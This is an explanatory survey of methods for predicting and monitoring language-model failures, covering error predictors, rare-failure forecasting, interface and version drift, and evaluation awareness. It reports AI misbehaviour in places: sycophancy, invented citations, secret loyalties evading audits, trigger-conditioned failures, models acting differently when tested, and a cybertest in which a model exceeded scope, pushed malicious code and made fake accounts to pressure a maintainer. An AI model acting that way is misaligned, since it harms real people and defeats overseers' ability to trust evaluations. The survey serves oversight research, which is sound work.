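A clinical prediction model takes 25 numbers and always returns the same number for the same patient. An auditor can change one input, keep the other 24 fixed and measure the effect exactly. Doing this for every input takes 26 predictions per patient, and one call to the tool can return an array of predictions.

Language models have no such list of inputs, and their replies vary. Suppose a certain phrase in the prompt raises a failure rate from 10% to 30%. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, a monitor needs about 60 replies to the prompt with the phrase and 60 without it. The monitor also has to come up with the phrase before it can run this test. And it needs a judge to decide which replies are failures, while Liu and Yang's program only had to compare numbers.

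The clinical flaws were also widespread. Even the rarest changed the predictions for 1% of patients, so a random sample of 300 patients would include at least one affected case 95% of the time. A fault in a language model may depend on who the user is or what they have just said. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that audits detected a behaviour limited to narrow conditions only when the auditor knew what to look for, and usually missed it even then.

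Still, the gap between the 96% success rate for the clinical models and the 35.5% for language models with plain chat doesn't measure how much harder text is to audit. GPT-6 Astra is a much stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5, and its prompt named the kinds of problem to report, while Haiku had to work out what kind of behaviour to look for.

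## Tests of whether past behaviour predicts new errors

A behavioural map records a target model's past errors, but people who rely on the model need to know where it will make new ones. To test whether a map helps predict these, a monitor builds it from one set of answers and commits to predictions about a separate set before checking how the target did. The predictions must also beat simpler ones that don't use a map.

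### Baselines and new kinds of task

Suppose a model answers 80% of an exam correctly. Someone who gives every new question an 80% chance of success will get the total about right but can't tell which questions the model will fail, so their predictions have an AUROC of 0.5. The model's average in each subject is a harder baseline to beat. So is how difficult people find each question, although this is an imperfect guide. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that models' activations reflect a model-specific kind of difficulty that differs systematically from human judgments.

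A method can have a high AUROC without giving early warning of a failure, because AUROC doesn't account for when the alarm goes off. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) studied replies that degenerate into endless repetition. A trivial rule based only on the reply's length had an almost perfect AUROC, presumably because a model stuck in a loop writes a lot. But a reply becomes long only after the repetition has started, so the rule gives no advance warning.

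How much the new questions differ from the old ones also matters. In the example of the model that miscounts days across the end of a month, fresh pairs of dates test whether the pattern holds for new items of a familiar kind. Questions about nights in a hotel or pages in a chapter test whether it extends to new kinds of task. A predictor can pass the test with dates just by learning which topics the target is bad at, but that doesn't help it predict errors on an unfamiliar topic.

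### Rating what each question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, predict failures from what a question demands. In their method, ADeLe, a language model rates each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the social sciences, and adds a score for how hard the answer is to guess. For example, in one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the reader has to say where Sally will look. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

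The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and gave them to 15 models, of which OpenAI's o1 was the most accurate. For each model, they trained a random forest (the average of many decision trees) on the model's successes and failures. It receives only a question's 19 ratings and returns a probability of success. They compared it with a random forest that receives a numerical summary of the question's words, and with Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text. The table gives each predictor's average AUROC, weighted towards the more accurate models.

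| What the predictor had not seen | 19 ratings | Summary of the words | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Whole tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks the ratings did no better than the fine-tuned Llama, but training them took four seconds per target, compared with 300 hours for Llama. On new benchmarks they did better than Llama and had the lowest calibration error, 0.037 against Llama's 0.121.

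Zhou and colleagues stress that average accuracy has an AUROC of 0.5. On familiar tasks this is a weak baseline, because anyone with the same data could separate easy tasks from hard ones by using the target model's average on each task as the prediction for its questions. A new benchmark has no such average, so the 0.747 is the more impressive result.

The 0.480 is below chance, and for GPT-4o the same predictor reached only 0.398. This may be because leaving out a benchmark that the target mostly fails raises the success rate in the remaining data. A predictor that has learned little beyond that rate will then overestimate the target's success on the hardest questions. Such below-chance results don't mean that the words of a question are themselves misleading.

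Prediction also worsened more for some models than for others. From familiar tasks to new benchmarks, the AUROC of the ratings fell from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o and from 0.853 to 0.710 for o1. The researchers attribute the larger drops to having too few questions hard enough for the best models and to gaps in the range of demands covered. Current models resemble o1 more than GPT-4o, so 0.710 is probably the better estimate of how well the ratings would predict their errors on new benchmarks.

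Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, which announced the study's publication in *Nature* in April 2026, describes the method as predicting success even on tasks a model has never encountered. That ability is limited. An AUROC of 0.747 means that, given one success and one failure, the method ranks them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

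The ratings also suggest which demand caused a failure. Zhou and colleagues define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the demand on the second scale exceeds its ability. This doesn't predict how the model will fail, for instance whether it will decline to answer or invent a source. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which is about measuring propensities as well as capabilities, uses the same ratings to predict the risk of failure before the target replies.

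Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, also predict errors before the target model answers. They look for sudden jumps around idioms and metaphors in the probabilities that the target assigns to the words of the question. They describe the method as suitable for black-box models, but it needs the probabilities of the input tokens, which a monitor that sees only text doesn't have.

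### Follow-up questions

Once the target has answered, a monitor can ask it about the answer. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, put about 50 yes-or-no questions to the target after each answer, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" and "Are you able to explain your answer?" Their method, QueRE, records the probability of "yes" for each one. A linear classifier, trained on answers already known to be right or wrong, then combines them into a score,

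score = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼ · P("yes" to question *j*).

The classifier weights a model's replies by how they correlate with its errors, whether or not the replies are true. If a model claims to be free of bias more often when it is wrong, the classifier gives that claim a negative weight. The method can therefore work even though models are poor at predicting their own failures when asked directly.

On programming-contest problems, the question about confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.52 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.42 for GPT-3.5, while QueRE reached 0.79 and 0.68. On school maths problems, QueRE reached 0.77 for GPT-3.5, only slightly above the 0.75 reached by a measure of how much the meaning of repeated answers varied.

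Sam and colleagues also trained the classifier on one set of questions and tested it on another. When trained on SQuAD and tested on Natural Questions, it reached an AUROC of 0.896, compared with 0.833 for agreement between repeated answers. In the other direction it reached 0.793, and the single question about confidence did almost as well, at 0.782. Both sets consist of short factual questions, so this is an easier test than predicting results on a new benchmark, as in ADeLe. A classifier trained on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 reached 0.83 on the 70-billion version.

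If the interface hides token probabilities, the monitor can estimate them by sending each question several times. In a test with GPT-3.5, this lowered AUROC by less than two points. But sending 50 questions ten times each would require 500 short replies for every answer checked.

The follow-up answers contain much more than information about correctness. A classifier using the same features could distinguish Llama models of different sizes almost perfectly. It could also detect, at least 99% of the time, whether a system prompt had instructed a GPT model to plant bugs in its code. A new system prompt might therefore shift the features even if the target's accuracy stayed the same, so the monitor would have to recheck the classifier that predicts errors. The researchers treat the features as abstract inputs and don't interpret individual answers.

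### A second model's probabilities

Many models now act as agents, calling tools to issue refunds, query databases or run code. A wrong action may take effect before anyone sees the result. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, October 2026) proposed giving a small open model the same instructions as the agent, along with the action the agent is about to take. The agent's own token probabilities are usually hidden, but the monitor can read the small model's.

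In the simplest version, the monitor asks the second model whether the action is correct and computes

P(yes)/(P(yes) + P(no)).

It can also check the details of a tool call, such as the date in a flight booking. For this it measures how probable the second model finds that exact date and compares the result with its probability when the user's request is removed:

log P(date | request) − log P(date | no request).

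The subtraction prevents a common default value from looking right merely because it is common.

On AppWorld, a benchmark of interactive coding tasks, the yes-or-no version predicted the agent's success with an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.788 for the agent's own stated confidence. Of the two, only the yes-or-no version beat a baseline that used just the length of the run.

AppWorld was one of the more favourable cases. Across five datasets, the advantage over the agent's own assessment averaged only 0.022. When the user had left out information that the call needed, the yes-or-no version scored 0.517, close to chance, and the check on individual values scored 0.573. A combination of methods reached 0.697. Zhao and colleagues recommend the combination as the default because it is rarely clear in advance which kind of error will occur.

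Repeating the request was a poor alternative for two of the agents. They made the same call in 94% to 96% of repetitions, so agreement between runs had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62. For two other agents, whose calls varied more, agreement had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.81, and the second model didn't clearly do better.

This method needs almost no record of the target's past errors, so it is easy to apply to a new target. The exception is when the usual value is wrong for an unusual request. The second model will then give the mistake a higher probability than the correct value, and the monitor needs labelled examples to find out where this happens. A second model is also likely to miss errors that it would have made itself, and Saban's results suggest that models share many of their failures. The researchers limit their claims to actions that one can judge by reading them. An invented citation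 would usually fall outside that limit, because the evidence against it isn't in the conversation.

One experiment tested whether showing an agent the score next to each tool result helps it correct itself. The share of tasks completed rose from 39.9% to 51.8% on a set of command-line tasks and from 59.5% to 73.1% on AppWorld. With random numbers in place of the scores, the agent did clearly worse on the command-line tasks but just as well on AppWorld. The improvement on AppWorld therefore can't have come from the information in the scores.

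### Forecasters trained on reasoning text

In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained models to predict a target model's behaviour from one example of its written reasoning and answer. The trained models forecast how likely the target is to give the same answer if asked again, and how much less likely it would be to give that answer if a certain part of the prompt were removed. To get training data, the researchers ran the target ten times on each prompt and, for the second forecast, ten more times on each shortened version.

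Each forecaster is a fine-tuned copy of the target. The method isn't purely black-box, because it requires the target's weights as well as its reasoning text.

The researchers scored the forecasts by rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecasts put the cases in the right order and 0 if they are no better than random. With the small model Qwen3.5-2B as the target, the forecaster scored 0.740 for repeated answers, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.224 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.267 from reading the same reasoning. For missing parts of the prompt, the forecaster scored 0.653, GPT-5.4 scored 0.417 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.522. The forecaster used less than a ten-thousandth of the larger models' estimated computation.

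Forecasting was much harder on new datasets. Levy and colleagues trained forecasters for OLMo-3-7B-Think on two datasets and tested them on a third, before and after up to about 600 steps of extra training on that dataset.

| New dataset | Missing parts: before | After | Repeated answers: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual claims (FEVEROUS) | 0.368 | 0.641 | 0.242 | 0.539 |
| Logic puzzles (RuleTaker) | 0.446 | 0.661 | 0.005 | 0.438 |
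| Maths word problems (TreeCut) | 0.650 | 0.846 | 0.118 | 0.193 |

Without extra training, the forecasts of repeated answers were of little use on logic puzzles and maths problems. A monitor would therefore need new runs of the target for each new kind of task, which forecasting was supposed to avoid.

Removing the reasoning text lowered the score for forecasting repeated answers from 0.568 to 0.316. For missing parts of the prompt, the score fell only from 0.723 to 0.714 when the prompt and answer were otherwise arranged in the same way. The researchers conclude that the removal substantially hurts both forecasts, but these figures support that only for repeated answers. Starting the forecaster from random weights lowered the scores to 0.477 and 0.534. This doesn't show that the forecaster needs the target's own weights, since another trained model might have been an equally good starting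 point.

Neither forecast predicts whether an answer is correct, since a model may give the same wrong answer every time. A low predicted chance that the model will repeat its answer can still be a sign that it may be guessing.

### How the monitor's picture of the target limits its accuracy

To predict whether a reply will have some fault, a monitor needs an estimate of what the target is likely to write and a standard for what counts as a fault. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) derives how much accuracy a monitor can lose if either is wrong. The theorem is about monitors that read a model's reasoning and predict a property of its output, but the same argument works for a monitor that sees only the prompt.

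They compare the monitor with an ideal one that knows exactly how probable each output is and judges every output correctly. The result is

accuracy lost ≤ √(2 × (information gap + elicitation error)).

The information gap measures how far the monitor's expectations differ from the target's real behaviour. If π(*o*) is the true probability of output *o* and *q*(*o*) is the monitor's estimate, the gap in a given situation is

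Σₒ π(*o*) ln(π(*o*)/*q*(*o*)),

which is zero only if the two agree. The theorem uses the average over situations. The elicitation error applies the same measure to the monitor's judgments of which outputs are faulty.

Suppose that in some situation 60% of the target's replies are faulty, but the monitor expects 40%. The monitor then always predicts no fault and is right 40% of the time, so it loses 20 percentage points of accuracy compared with an ideal monitor, which always predicts a fault. The information gap is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.081. If the monitor judges faults perfectly, the theorem's upper bound on the loss is √(2 × 0.081), or about 40 points.

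A larger gap doesn't always reduce accuracy. If the true rate is 30% and the monitor estimates 10%, the gap is 0.154, but it and the ideal monitor both predict no fault and are right 70% of the time. The theorem guarantees that a monitor with an accurate picture of the target comes close to the best possible accuracy, but it doesn't imply that a monitor with a less accurate picture must do worse. The best possible accuracy may also be low. In the 60% case, even the ideal monitor is wrong on 40% of replies, because the target's replies vary at random.

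The gap disappears if the monitor runs the target again from the same point to see what comes next, rather than asking it to describe what it would do. For current models, Anwar and colleagues expect errors of judgment to matter more than the information gap, because these models have only a limited ability to hide meaning in their reasoning.

### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

In the tests so far, the monitor predicted whether an answer would be right or recur. A model's answers to differently worded questions about one case can also predict each other. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments with two possible outcomes. They asked each model 16 questions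 about every case, three for the probability in different forms and thirteen for a decision.

Their statistical model assumes that one hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision *j*,

ln(P(yes)/P(no)) = α_j + β_j ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)),

with β_j above zero, so that a higher *z* always makes "yes" more likely. They estimated *z* from some of the answers and predicted the rest.

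Some questions stated a threshold, such as recommending a test if the risk is above 20%. Others offered a bet that gains *r* points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise, which is worth taking if the risk is above 1/(*r* + 1). A bet with *r* = 4 therefore has the same 20% threshold as the test. If *z* is 0.25, the model should recommend the test and take that bet, but refuse a bet with *r* = 2, whose threshold is 33%.

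For the most capable models, the predictions ranked answers correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons. The researchers then fitted the statistical model on two of the three ways of posing the decision and tested it on the third, and did the same with the three domains. For the best models, the AUROC stayed close to 1 in both tests and when the two were combined. Weaker models were much less predictable in these tests. Some of them also required a higher probability before saying yes when the decision was posed as a bet, which is a failure pattern that a map could record.

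A monitor may not need all 16 questions, because in the best models a single request for a probability provided more than 90% of the predictive power.

None of this shows that a model believes anything about the patient. A program could read only the patient's age and look up its reply in one of 16 tables, all with "yes" more often for older patients. One number would predict all its answers, and the method would infer something very close to age, but few people would say that the program believes the patient has kidney disease. Success in a new domain rules out a program this crude, but other mechanisms that combine evidence and follow instructions could produce the same answers without anything resembling a human belief.

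Some philosophers hold that having a belief just means being predictable in this way, and on their view the results come close to settling whether the models have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder claim that "belief" is a useful abstraction for prediction, and they don't rely on the philosophers' view. They accept that a sceptic could agree with every result and still deny that the models have beliefs.

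It is also unclear whether the number would represent the model's belief, because it depends on the particular run as well as the model. The researchers had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability after each attempt. About half of the variation in these probabilities depended on which reasoning the model had written.

Predicting an answer is also different from predicting an error. If *z* is 0.9 for a healthy patient, the monitor can correctly predict that the model will recommend a test, but it needs other evidence to detect that the model has misjudged the patient.

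### What a warning is worth

Suppose a target gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. A monitor flags 80% of the wrong answers (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the correct ones unflagged (its specificity). It catches 40 errors and flags 95 of the 950 correct answers. Of its 135 flags, 40, or about 30%, are on wrong answers.

Checking the 135 flagged answers finds 40 errors, while checking 135 answers at random finds about seven. Only ten of the 865 unflagged answers are wrong, so a user who relies on those alone faces an error rate of 1.2% instead of 5%. If every check takes the same effort and always finds the error, checking a flagged answer is worthwhile when avoiding an error is worth more than about 3.4 checks. For an answer chosen at random, avoiding an error has to be worth more than 20 checks.

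This example is rather optimistic. If the monitor's scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, 80% sensitivity at 90% specificity corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.93. The table applies the same assumption to other values, with specificity kept at 90% and 50 errors in 1,000 answers.

| AUROC | Where a value like this occurred | Errors caught | Flags raised | Share of flags that are right |
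|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.747 | ADeLe ratings, new benchmarks | 18 | 113 | 16% |
| 0.788 | Agent's own confidence, AppWorld | 22 | 117 | 19% |
| 0.839 | ADeLe ratings, familiar tasks | 27 | 122 | 22% |
| 0.894 | Second model, AppWorld | 34 | 129 | 26% |
| 0.933 | The example above | 40 | 135 | 30% |

At this error rate, the second model's advantage on AppWorld would let it catch 12 more errors for the same number of false alarms. If 200 of the 1,000 answers were wrong instead of 50, the monitor in the example would flag 240 answers, 160 of them correctly.

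### Failures too rare to appear in a small test

A prompt that fails one time in ten will pass five trials in a row 59% of the time. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (September 2026) studied how to choose which prompts to test further after they pass a short test. They ran 5,694 safety-test prompts five times each on Qwen 2.5 7B, then trained a classifier on the results and the prompts' wording. They used it to rank the 4,923 prompts that had produced no unsafe reply. The classifier scored each prompt without training on any other prompt with the same intent.

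They also ran every prompt another 150 times. Of the 4,923 clean prompts, 16.0% now failed at least once, compared with 40.8% of the tenth that the classifier had ranked as riskiest. Retesting only that tenth would thus have found about a quarter of the clean prompts that failed. For a second model, Gemma 3n, the figures were 3.8% overall and 7.1% for the riskiest tenth.

Most of this gain arose because prompts similar to known failures are more likely to fail. For Qwen, the tenth of prompts that the classifier rated riskiest contained 2.54 times as many hidden failures as a random tenth. Ranking prompts by their similarity to the five nearest known failures gave 2.40 times as many, a difference within the margin of error.

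The five trials had already measured Qwen's overall rate of unsafe replies well, since it was 7.50% in the short test and 7.54% in the long one. But the number of prompts known to produce an unsafe reply doubled, from 771 to 1,554.

Some of these new failures may be mistakes by the LLM judge, whose verdicts matched a human's on only 80% of 200 replies. Over 150 trials, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 1,000 would mark 14% of prompts with only safe replies as having failed at least once. The much lower total for Gemma suggests that the judge was not this unreliable on Gemma's replies, but Broadwater and Broadwater would need human checks of the newly found failures to settle the question for Qwen.

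Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, go further and forecast failures that nobody has yet seen. They start from the fact that each prompt has its own probability *p* of producing a harmful reply, even if that probability is tiny. The highest value of *p* in a sample rises as the sample grows, and they found that it tends to do so in a regular way. If one plots

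ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

against the logarithm of the number of prompts, the highest values lie close to a straight line. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest values in a small sample and extend it to a larger one.

Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a *p* of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a *p* of at least 10⁻⁴. On a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by two-thirds. The riskiest prompt should therefore have a *p* of about 10⁻²·⁷ among 10,000 prompts and about 10⁻¹·⁸ among 100,000. Someone monitoring the model who had seen no failure in 1,000 replies could thus expect some prompt among 100,000 to fail about once in 60 attempts.

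In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error across all combinations of sample sizes and models was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. Only 34% of the forecasts were underestimates, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the values of ψ.

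A monitor with text-only access would need many replies to do this. Jones and colleagues mostly computed *p* from token probabilities, as the chance of one particular harmful text or keyword. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* explains that in some cases they instead sampled large numbers of replies. When *p* is 10⁻⁴, the behaviour appears on average once in about 10,000 replies to the same prompt.

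The forecast also assumes that users' prompts come from the same population as the test prompts. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) warns that rare failures can become much more likely when conditions change, such as when a model behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Extrapolating from failure probabilities measured before then would not predict that failure. Hilton considers white-box methods more promising for such cases, though his team tested them only on very small models, with one to four layers.

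## Observation of deployed models across users, settings and versions

A prediction based on past answers is reliable only while the model and its users stay roughly the same. Developers replace models every few months, and the same model can behave differently in an app and through an API. A chatbot that has stored notes about someone may answer that person differently than it would answer a stranger. A model may also recognise a test and respond to it differently from a real request.

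### Fifty published findings on newer models

To find out how long findings about language models stay true, Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 widely cited ones on 20 models from eight developers. The models came out between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, Queen and Zou ran the same set-up on every model and fitted a trend line to the size of the effect by release date. They then compared the line's value on 30 September 2026 with the original result:

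relative effect = fitted effect in September 2026 / effect in the original paper.

They class a finding as expired if this ratio is a fifth or less.

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% |
| Persists | 8 | 16% |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% |

The high rate of invented citations is among the findings that no longer hold for newer models. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews and found that 55% of its citations were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely made up a citation. "Rarely" here could mean a fitted rate of up to 11%, but in a blog post, Turner (2026) interprets the results as showing a rate at or near zero for the leading models.

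Naser's March 2026 audit nevertheless found no match for more than half of the citations from the small model haiku-4.5. A trend line describes the whole panel of models, and as Queen and Zou point out, a finding can expire even if the effect remains strong in some of them, so a monitor can't assume that the model it watches has stopped fabricating. Models also still invent names of software packages and make things up about niche subjects, though both findings have weakened.

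Another expired finding is that models abandon correct answers when challenged. A study by UNESCO and University College London, which BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) covered in November, suggests that they still do. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that all 15 models in the study gave up a significant share of their correct answers about the climate, mostly at the first objection. The UNESCO report gives no results by model, so readers can't tell whether older or smaller models account for much of this. The two results may also be compatible, because a finding that models abandon half of their correct answers would count as expired if the share fell to 10%, which some people would still call significant.

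Illingworth ran a similar test on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using three false claims and pressing each one in three ways, by disagreeing, pretending to be an expert, and making up evidence. Only one chatbot gave way, and the title suggests it was ChatGPT. But each chatbot had only nine conversations, and one that gives way 28% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of never giving way in nine independent conversations.

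Models now adjust their praise to the user's preference more strongly than they did in the original study. Illingworth gives an everyday example in which an AI tool praises a poem, then agrees that it is trash as soon as its author says so. This form of sycophancy may have grown while another faded because developers can grade factual answers against a key and train a model to keep the correct ones, but there is no key for the quality of a poem. A map with a single entry for sycophancy would not have shown this difference.

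The Russian magazine TechInsider reports that findings that expired had lasted about 16 months on average. Models stopped reasoning too long about simple arithmetic within about six weeks of the finding's publication, while stereotyped descriptions of Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

These lifetimes may not apply to faults in general. Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings, which developers had the most reason to fix, and newer models may have been trained on the published prompts. A fault known to only one monitor could last much longer.

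### The website and the programming interface

Most people use chatbots through an app or website, where the developer may add a system prompt, filters, or a router that passes sensitive messages to another model. Most researchers instead test them through an API, an interface that lets software send prompts to a model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) examined whether this difference matters when a user drifts into delusions or conspiracy theories.

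They tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through both the website and the API, using 14 opening messages on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 exchanges in each of the 56 conversations. On the website, research assistants copied every message across by hand. Two research assistants graded each reply for four harmful behaviours, including sycophancy and treating a delusion as true, and four helpful ones, including pushing back and referring the user to outside help.

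ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website. On the website, it also referred users to help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 showed more harmful behaviour on the website than through the API, though the difference was smaller. OpenAI's documentation nevertheless presents the two API models as a way to test what the website runs.

On the website, ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as ChatGPT-5. Given the differences between interfaces, this implies a ratio of about six or more through the API. A monitor with only API access would therefore have overestimated how much ChatGPT had improved.

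On the website, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 referred users to help about equally often on average, but at different points in the conversation. ChatGPT-4o did so most at the fourth exchange and less after that, while ChatGPT-5 did so increasingly often until near the end.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 API results with mid-August results that the SpiralBench project had published for the same 14 prompts. In August, the ChatGPT-5 endpoint, the address to which software sends prompts for that model, produced about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October the ratio was roughly reversed, although the endpoint's name had not changed. ChatGPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same, so a change in the simulated user or the judge is unlikely to explain the reversal.

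One of the two endpoints Kirgis and colleagues tested was stable over the same period, so their conclusion that such changes make safety testing practically pointless is too strong. The study is also small, and the two human graders' scores for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41, though the main results were the same with either grader or with an LLM judge. Still, a rate measured through an API in August may be wrong for website users in October, so each entry in a map should record the interface as well as the date.

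### Differences between users

Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats on the website, so ChatGPT had no memory of the user. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes how researchers at MIT and Penn State studied the effect of memory. They recruited 38 people to use a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks. Participants sent an average of 90 queries each, all in one continuous conversation. The researchers then compared how five models behaved with and without this history.

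Four of the five models were more agreeable when they had the user's conversation history. A condensed profile of the user, stored in the model's memory, had the largest effect. But random text from invented conversations, which contained nothing about the user, also made some models more agreeable, so the length of a conversation may matter as well as its content. The history made models mirror a user's political views more only if it revealed something about those views. Participants said the models inferred their politics correctly about half the time.

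A monitor that starts every probe in an empty conversation will probably underestimate how readily a model agrees with its regular users. It could repeat the probes with a realistic user profile and, as a control, with unrelated text of the same length. But more agreement isn't always an error, because personal advice often has no single right answer and a user's circumstances can be a good reason to change the advice.

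Two users without any stored history can also experience different failure rates, because they ask for different things. In November 2026, Zhao argued that reliability should be assessed for particular users and conditions of use. In one of Zhao's examples, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's requests resemble the first test and the rest resemble the second, the expected failure rate is 12.7%. With the opposite mix, it is 41.2%.

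Users also word the same request differently. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning shifted LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. To estimate the effect on a particular group of users, a monitor needs data on which formats they use and how often.

A system with many known faults can still be reliable. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Likewise, an automated search can add dozens of entries to a behavioural map for failures that hardly any user will encounter. To estimate how often a group of users will see a failure, the monitor has to weight each entry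 by how often their requests meet its conditions.

### Models that recognise a test

All these measurements assume that the target treats a probe like a request from a user. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, can undermine this assumption. Suppose the target recognises a share *s* of the probes as tests. It fails at a rate *T* on those and at a rate *U* on the others, and *U* is also its failure rate in real use. Then

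measured rate = *sT* + (1 − *s*)*U*.

If the measured rate is 12% and the target recognised 40% of the probes, *U* could be as high as 20%, if the target never failed on a probe it recognised. If it recognised 90% of the probes, *U* could be anything up to 100%. Sending more probes of the same kind makes the measured rate more precise but doesn't narrow this range.

The risk that a model answers differently because it recognises a test probably varies between failure patterns. Recognising a test can't give a model a fact it lacks, though it may make the model more likely to decline to answer. Tests of whether a model accepts a false premise seem more vulnerable, because a question about an invented substance can look like a trick.

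The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied evaluation awareness in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). It gave four models simulated work as research assistants in an AI laboratory and examined both their tendency to distinguish tests from real use and their ability to do so. The two can differ because a model may be able to recognise a test without mentioning it. A monitor that estimates *s* by counting remarks about testing may therefore get too low a figure.

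In an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 behaved badly even though it often reasoned that its targets were simulated. This differs from the common worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. AISI had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's safeguards against cyberattacks off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the most serious case, according to AISI's own analysis (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

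Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. A mistaken belief about the targets can't easily explain all of its attacks, because it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

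Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other providers. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better in AISI's tests, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the evaluation explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

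### Realistic probes and real traffic

A monitor can make its probes harder to recognise by basing them on real conversations, keeping the spelling mistakes and irrelevant details, and by mixing trick questions with ordinary ones. If this lowers *s*, the measured rate is a better guide to real use. Tests of agents that can take actions, however, cannot be fully realistic, because the agents must not have access to real people and systems.

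A monitor can also measure how much signs of a test affect the target's failure rate, as it measures sycophancy by changing only the user's stated belief. It sends each task in two versions, one worded like an exam question and one like a request from someone at work, and compares the failure rates. A difference suggests that the target responds to the wording, and the work version is probably the better guide to real use. If there is no difference, either the signs have no effect or the target detected a test in both versions.

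Sorting existing runs by whether the model's reasoning mentions a test takes less work than doing new runs, but the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, strange tasks might produce both more remarks about testing and more failures. The Mythos 5 results also show that a model can give poor reasons for thinking a situation is simulated.

A monitor who checks real traffic doesn't have to guess what users send. In April 2025, according to TechInsider, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after release because users complained that it responded enthusiastically to any idea they had, even harmful ones. Complaints can reveal a fault but not its rate, since many users who receive flattery have no reason to report it. A provider can estimate the rate by having people grade a random sample of conversations.

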